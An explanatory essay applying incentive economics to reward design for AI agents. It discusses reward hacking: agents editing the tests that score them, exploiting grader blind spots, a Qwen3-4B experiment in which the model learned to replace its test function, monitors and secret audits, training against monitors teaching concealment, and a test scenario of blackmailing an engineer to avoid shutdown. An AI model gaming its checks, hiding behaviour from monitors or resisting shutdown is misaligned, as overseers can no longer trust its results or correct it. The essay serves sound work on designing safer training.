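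*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target. Suppose she earns a $1,000 bonus for 100 sales. On the last day of the month she has made 80, and ten customers are ready to buy. Ten more sales won't earn the bonus, so she asks the customers to wait, which gives her a head start on next month. If she earned $10 for each sale instead, she would have no reason to delay them, because they would be worth $100 in either month.

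The model assumes that the worker's attitude to risk doesn't change with wealth, that the cost of effort is financial and that conditions stay the same throughout. Holmström and Milgrom think it best suits short periods, such as a month or a quarter. A policy in training has no comparable attitude to risk, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but targets cause the same problem. An agent that is rewarded only for passing 90% of its tests gets no more reward for fixing another bug once it has reached 90%.

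The result doesn't favour a single overall score, because an employer can count several kinds of event and pay a different rate for each. It doesn't justify adding up step scores either. A sum is the same kind of rule, but a high-scoring line of reasoning may be worth nothing, whereas each sale is worth something to the employer. Rewarding every such line also encourages padding.

The American bank Wells Fargo had this problem with its staff. It measured branch managers' performance daily and strongly rewarded them for selling extra products to existing customers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. According to Holmström, these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but cost it $185 million in penalties.

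Another of Holmström's results, the informativeness principle, supports finer scoring. An extra measure is worth using if and only if it adds information about what the worker did. For example, a burglary is some evidence that a homeowner took too few precautions. If the amount stolen adds no further evidence, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss. By this principle, step scores are useful when they can reveal bad reasoning behind a right answer. But the principle comes from a model in which the worker chooses only how hard to work and can't game the extra measure.

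### Effort moves to what the score measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers with several duties. Teachers paid according to test results, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

One of their results concerns a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not how much attention he pays to detail. Suppose that effort spent on one comes at the expense of the other, that the job is worthless without attention to detail, and that the builder is willing to do some work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads him to put all his effort into speed, so the owner does best to pay only the fixed fee.

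These assumptions are strong. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding work on the measured task can improve the unmeasured one too. Mathematics is closer to this case, because sound steps make a right answer more likely.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) use this argument to prove that AI agents neglect unmeasured qualities. They assume that an agent has limited effort to divide, and that its behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on its designers' actual goals, which it has absorbed to some extent.

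How much an agent neglects an unscored quality depends on how strongly the score drives its behaviour. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the score covers only one of them, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, the agent would split its effort evenly. If the score and the designers' real aims have equal influence, the scored quality gets 80% of the effort. If the score has 90% of the influence, the scored quality gets 99%.

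Giving an agent more tools makes it harder to measure everything, because it can misuse each tool and combine tools badly. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so if every pair matters, there are 55 things to check. With 20 tools, there are 210. A developer who can run three checks per tool would cover 55% of them with 10 tools but only 29% with 20. In practice the gap may be smaller, since one test of the final result can cover many pairs.

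### When more steps mean more holes

Finer scoring can make a reward either easier or harder to exploit. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that the grader misses. The chance that at least one step has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one flawed step is enough to earn an undeserved reward, each additional step gives the system another chance to earn one.

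Now suppose that a false result requires three wrong steps, and that the grader has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. In this case, each additional step the grader checks makes a false result less likely to pass.

A policy in training can remove this protection. Suppose the grader catches every kind of mistake except one, such as dividing by a quantity that could be zero. At first, the missed kind makes up 5% of the policy's mistakes, so three random mistakes all get through one time in 8,000. But solutions that get through earn higher scores, so each update makes the missed kind more common. Once it makes up half of the policy's mistakes, three all get through one time in eight, and once it makes up all of them, the grader catches nothing.

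A second grader helps only if it misses different mistakes. Two graders that learned from the same labels may well miss the same ones.

### Questions for a designer

In training, nobody has to bribe the policy, so much of the break-even condition for fixers drops out. The cases still suggest five questions to ask before rewarding a step or a result:

- Who controls the event and its measurement? An agent always controls its own steps, but it shouldn't be able to edit the tests or records that determine its score.
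- How strongly does the event affect the result? If a bad step usually spoils the result, rewarding the result discourages the bad step. If it doesn't, somebody has to check the step itself.
- How does the reward combine the scores? A sum invites padding, while a minimum invites the policy to attempt very little.
- How hard will the developer train the policy on the scores? A grader that is good enough to choose between a few finished answers may not survive thousands of updates.
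- Does the policy know which steps the grader will check? If so, it can do those steps well and neglect the others.

Cheating in schools shows why it matters who controls the measurement. In Atlanta, teachers corrected their students' answers on a 2009 test, and an investigation found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. A retest can expose this if someone other than the teachers supervises it. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* describes closely monitored retests of classes that an algorithm had flagged for likely cheating. Scores in those classes fell by more than a full grade level.

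### Comparing the options

| Option | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only the result | The agent can't alter the check and sometimes passes it | Bad reasoning can earn full reward, and the policy learns little if every attempt fails |
| Reward steps only when every attempt fails | Hard tasks with a secure check on the result | It relies on the grader where the grader is least accurate |
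| Audit random steps | Work that is too long to check in full | It needs a large penalty and a reliable auditor |
| Reward the result and only monitor the steps | The grader is useful but easy to game | It can find problems but doesn't correct them |

Rewarding only the result is the simplest option, but it can be slow on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that their small policy failed every attempt on 46% of the MATH problems, and that one pass through the problems only reduced this to 40%. Problems where every attempt fails may even undo some of what the policy has learned, because the only remaining influence on the update is a penalty for moving away from the original model.

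The VeriGate method uses step scores only on problems where every answer was wrong. Much of the benefit of this restriction comes from preventing damage. On the MATH-500 test, the small policy got only 14.2% right after training on the product of its step scores alone. It got 39.6% right when training used that product only on problems where every answer was wrong, about the same as after training on answers alone.

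The restriction also depends on a secure check. If a coding agent edits its tests so that some attempts pass, VeriGate won't use the step scores just when they might have exposed the cheating. MONA removes the incentive to prepare such a hack several steps in advance, but it needs an overseer who can judge each step well.

### How many steps to audit

*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) explains when inspectors should keep their checks secret. Suppose a driver gains V by speeding on a mile of road and pays a fine K if caught. There are Z miles of road and G police officers, who can each patrol one mile. If drivers don't know where the officers are, the expected fine for speeding on a mile is KG/Z. Drivers obey the limit everywhere if this is more than V and speed everywhere if it is less.

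If the police announce their locations, drivers slow down on the patrolled miles, as long as the fine (K) exceeds the benefit of speeding (V), and speed on all the others. Secrecy is better when there are enough officers or the fine is high enough. Otherwise, announcing the locations at least protects part of the road.

The same formula works for an agent whose task has 20 steps, of which an auditor can check four. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for each step where it cuts corners.

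| Penalty if caught | Expected penalty per step under secret checks | Steps done properly under secret checks | Steps done properly if the agent knows which four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 20 | 4 |

The penalty has to be above 5 for secret checks to work. If the auditor notices only half of the faults in the steps it checks, the penalty has to be above 10.

A policy doesn't need to calculate these odds, because training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward on average. But the checks have to be unpredictable. If the auditor always picks the longest steps, the policy can learn to do those well, just as it could if the developer had announced which steps would be checked.

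Secret checks can be useful even when they don't deter anything. Lazear notes that a tax authority with few auditors collects more money by keeping its audits secret, since people who cheat on everything pay fines. A developer who secretly audits an AI system's work gains information instead of money, because the audits can reveal faults in any part of the work.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

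A developer who finds cheating during training can penalise the cheating answer or leave it out of the update. Researchers compared these responses by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let it replace the function that tested its code. Without any safeguard, the model found the loophole within about 100 updates, and after training it exploited the loophole 79% of the time.

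Penalties prevented cheating more reliably than discarding did. With a monitor that never made mistakes, the cheating rate was about zero with penalties and 0.9% with discarding. The researchers also tried less accurate monitors, including a language model that judged the answers. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in one run with penalties and four runs with discarding. Each combination had only three runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

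Lazear's formula helps explain the results. Working code earned 3 points and the correct format earned 0.5, so an undetected cheat got 3.5 and an honest failure got 0.5. The penalty for a flagged answer was 3. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, the expected penalty is 2.7, which is less than the 3 points gained by cheating. Cheating therefore earns 0.8 points on average, more than honest failure. One run with a 90% accurate monitor ended with a lot of cheating. Ignoring honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake, a penalty above about 3.3 would make cheating worse than honest failure.

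Discarding flagged answers gives the policy no penalty for the cheats the monitor catches, and it still earns full reward for those the monitor misses. Even with a perfect monitor, the model kept a related habit of replacing the test function, because it could do this in answers that were also correct. The replacements became more common during training.

Penalties can also do harm when the monitor wrongly flags an honest answer, because the update discourages everything in that answer, including good code. With equally accurate monitors, models trained by discarding flagged answers did slightly better on the programming problems than models trained with penalties. Discarding may therefore be preferable when false alarms are common and cheating is rare.

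Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to conceal the behaviour that the monitor looks for.

### Keeping some checks out of training

A developer can avoid most of this pressure by leaving the step scores out of the reward and using them only for monitoring. Training then doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting the grader's mistakes. If the step scores fall while the results improve, a person can read some of the work and fix the task or the test.

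If the developer keeps discarding training runs that set off the monitor, there is still some pressure toward faults the monitor misses, because runs with those faults may survive. But this pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training on the scores.

Tests of a model's behaviour need similar protection. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built on fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Researchers at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas with answers in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when more of the answers discussed the model's ethics and values.

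But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Someone who saw only the 3% figure would have thought the problem was almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Training worked better with examples in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model improved as much on the original test with about 1/28 as much text, and also did better in an audit. A lower rate on the test can therefore come from a broad improvement or a narrow one, and the developer needs a separate audit to tell which. These experiments trained the model to imitate good answers instead of rewarding it, so they are evidence about overfitting to a test more than about reward hacking.

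### An agent that compiles monthly accounts

Suppose a developer is training an agent to compile a company's monthly accounts from invoices, bank statements and contracts. *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, requires models to record each transaction, cite the supporting documents, produce a balance sheet and flag contradictions between documents. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. Accuracy was low when the entries and citations also had to be right.

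The agent shouldn't be able to edit the bank statement. Even then, if its records differ from the statement by $840, it can invent an $840 "miscellaneous expense" to make them match. The developer should therefore require a supporting document for every adjustment.

Some errors pass the obvious checks. A balance sheet must show assets equal to liabilities plus equity, the owners' share of the company. If the company pays $12,000 for repairs, both its assets and its equity should fall by $12,000. Suppose the agent records the payment as a purchase of equipment. Cash falls by $12,000, but equipment rises by the same amount, so total assets and equity don't change. The balance sheet still balances and the cash still matches the bank statement, but profit is $12,000 too high. Somebody has to compare the entry with the invoice to catch the error.

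If the developer rewards each correct entry, the agent can earn more by splitting one invoice into several entries. If the reward is the lowest score of any entry, the agent can raise it by leaving out a difficult invoice. Scoring the agent on each document it receives is safer, because the agent doesn't control how many there are. An invoice with no entry would then count as a failure.

Random audits are better at finding repeated mistakes than rare ones. An auditor who checks 40 of 400 entries has about a 35% chance of finding an error if four entries are wrong, and about a 99% chance if 40 are. The auditor could also check every invoice above $10,000. The limit should apply to invoices rather than entries, because the agent could avoid a limit on entries by recording a $12,000 bill as two entries of $6,000.

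The developer could base the main reward on past months for which accountants have already produced audited accounts. Comparing the agent's total for each category, such as repairs or equipment, with the audited total would catch the misclassified bill without scoring every step. If all of the agent's attempts at a month fail, step scores could show which came closest. A company that uses a finished agent without training it further can check every entry with a second model, and those checks won't teach the agent to evade them.

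Contradictions between documents need a separate measure. An agent rewarded for its final figures has little reason to report that an invoice and a contract disagree. The developer could plant some contradictions, reward the agent for finding them, and penalize false alarms so that it doesn't gain by flagging everything.

Another option is to follow Holmström and Milgrom's advice and give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. One agent could match payments to the bank statement and be trained heavily on its accuracy. A second could look for contradictions and doubtful entries, with little or no training on a score. An accountant should still review a sample of both agents' work and keep the results out of training.
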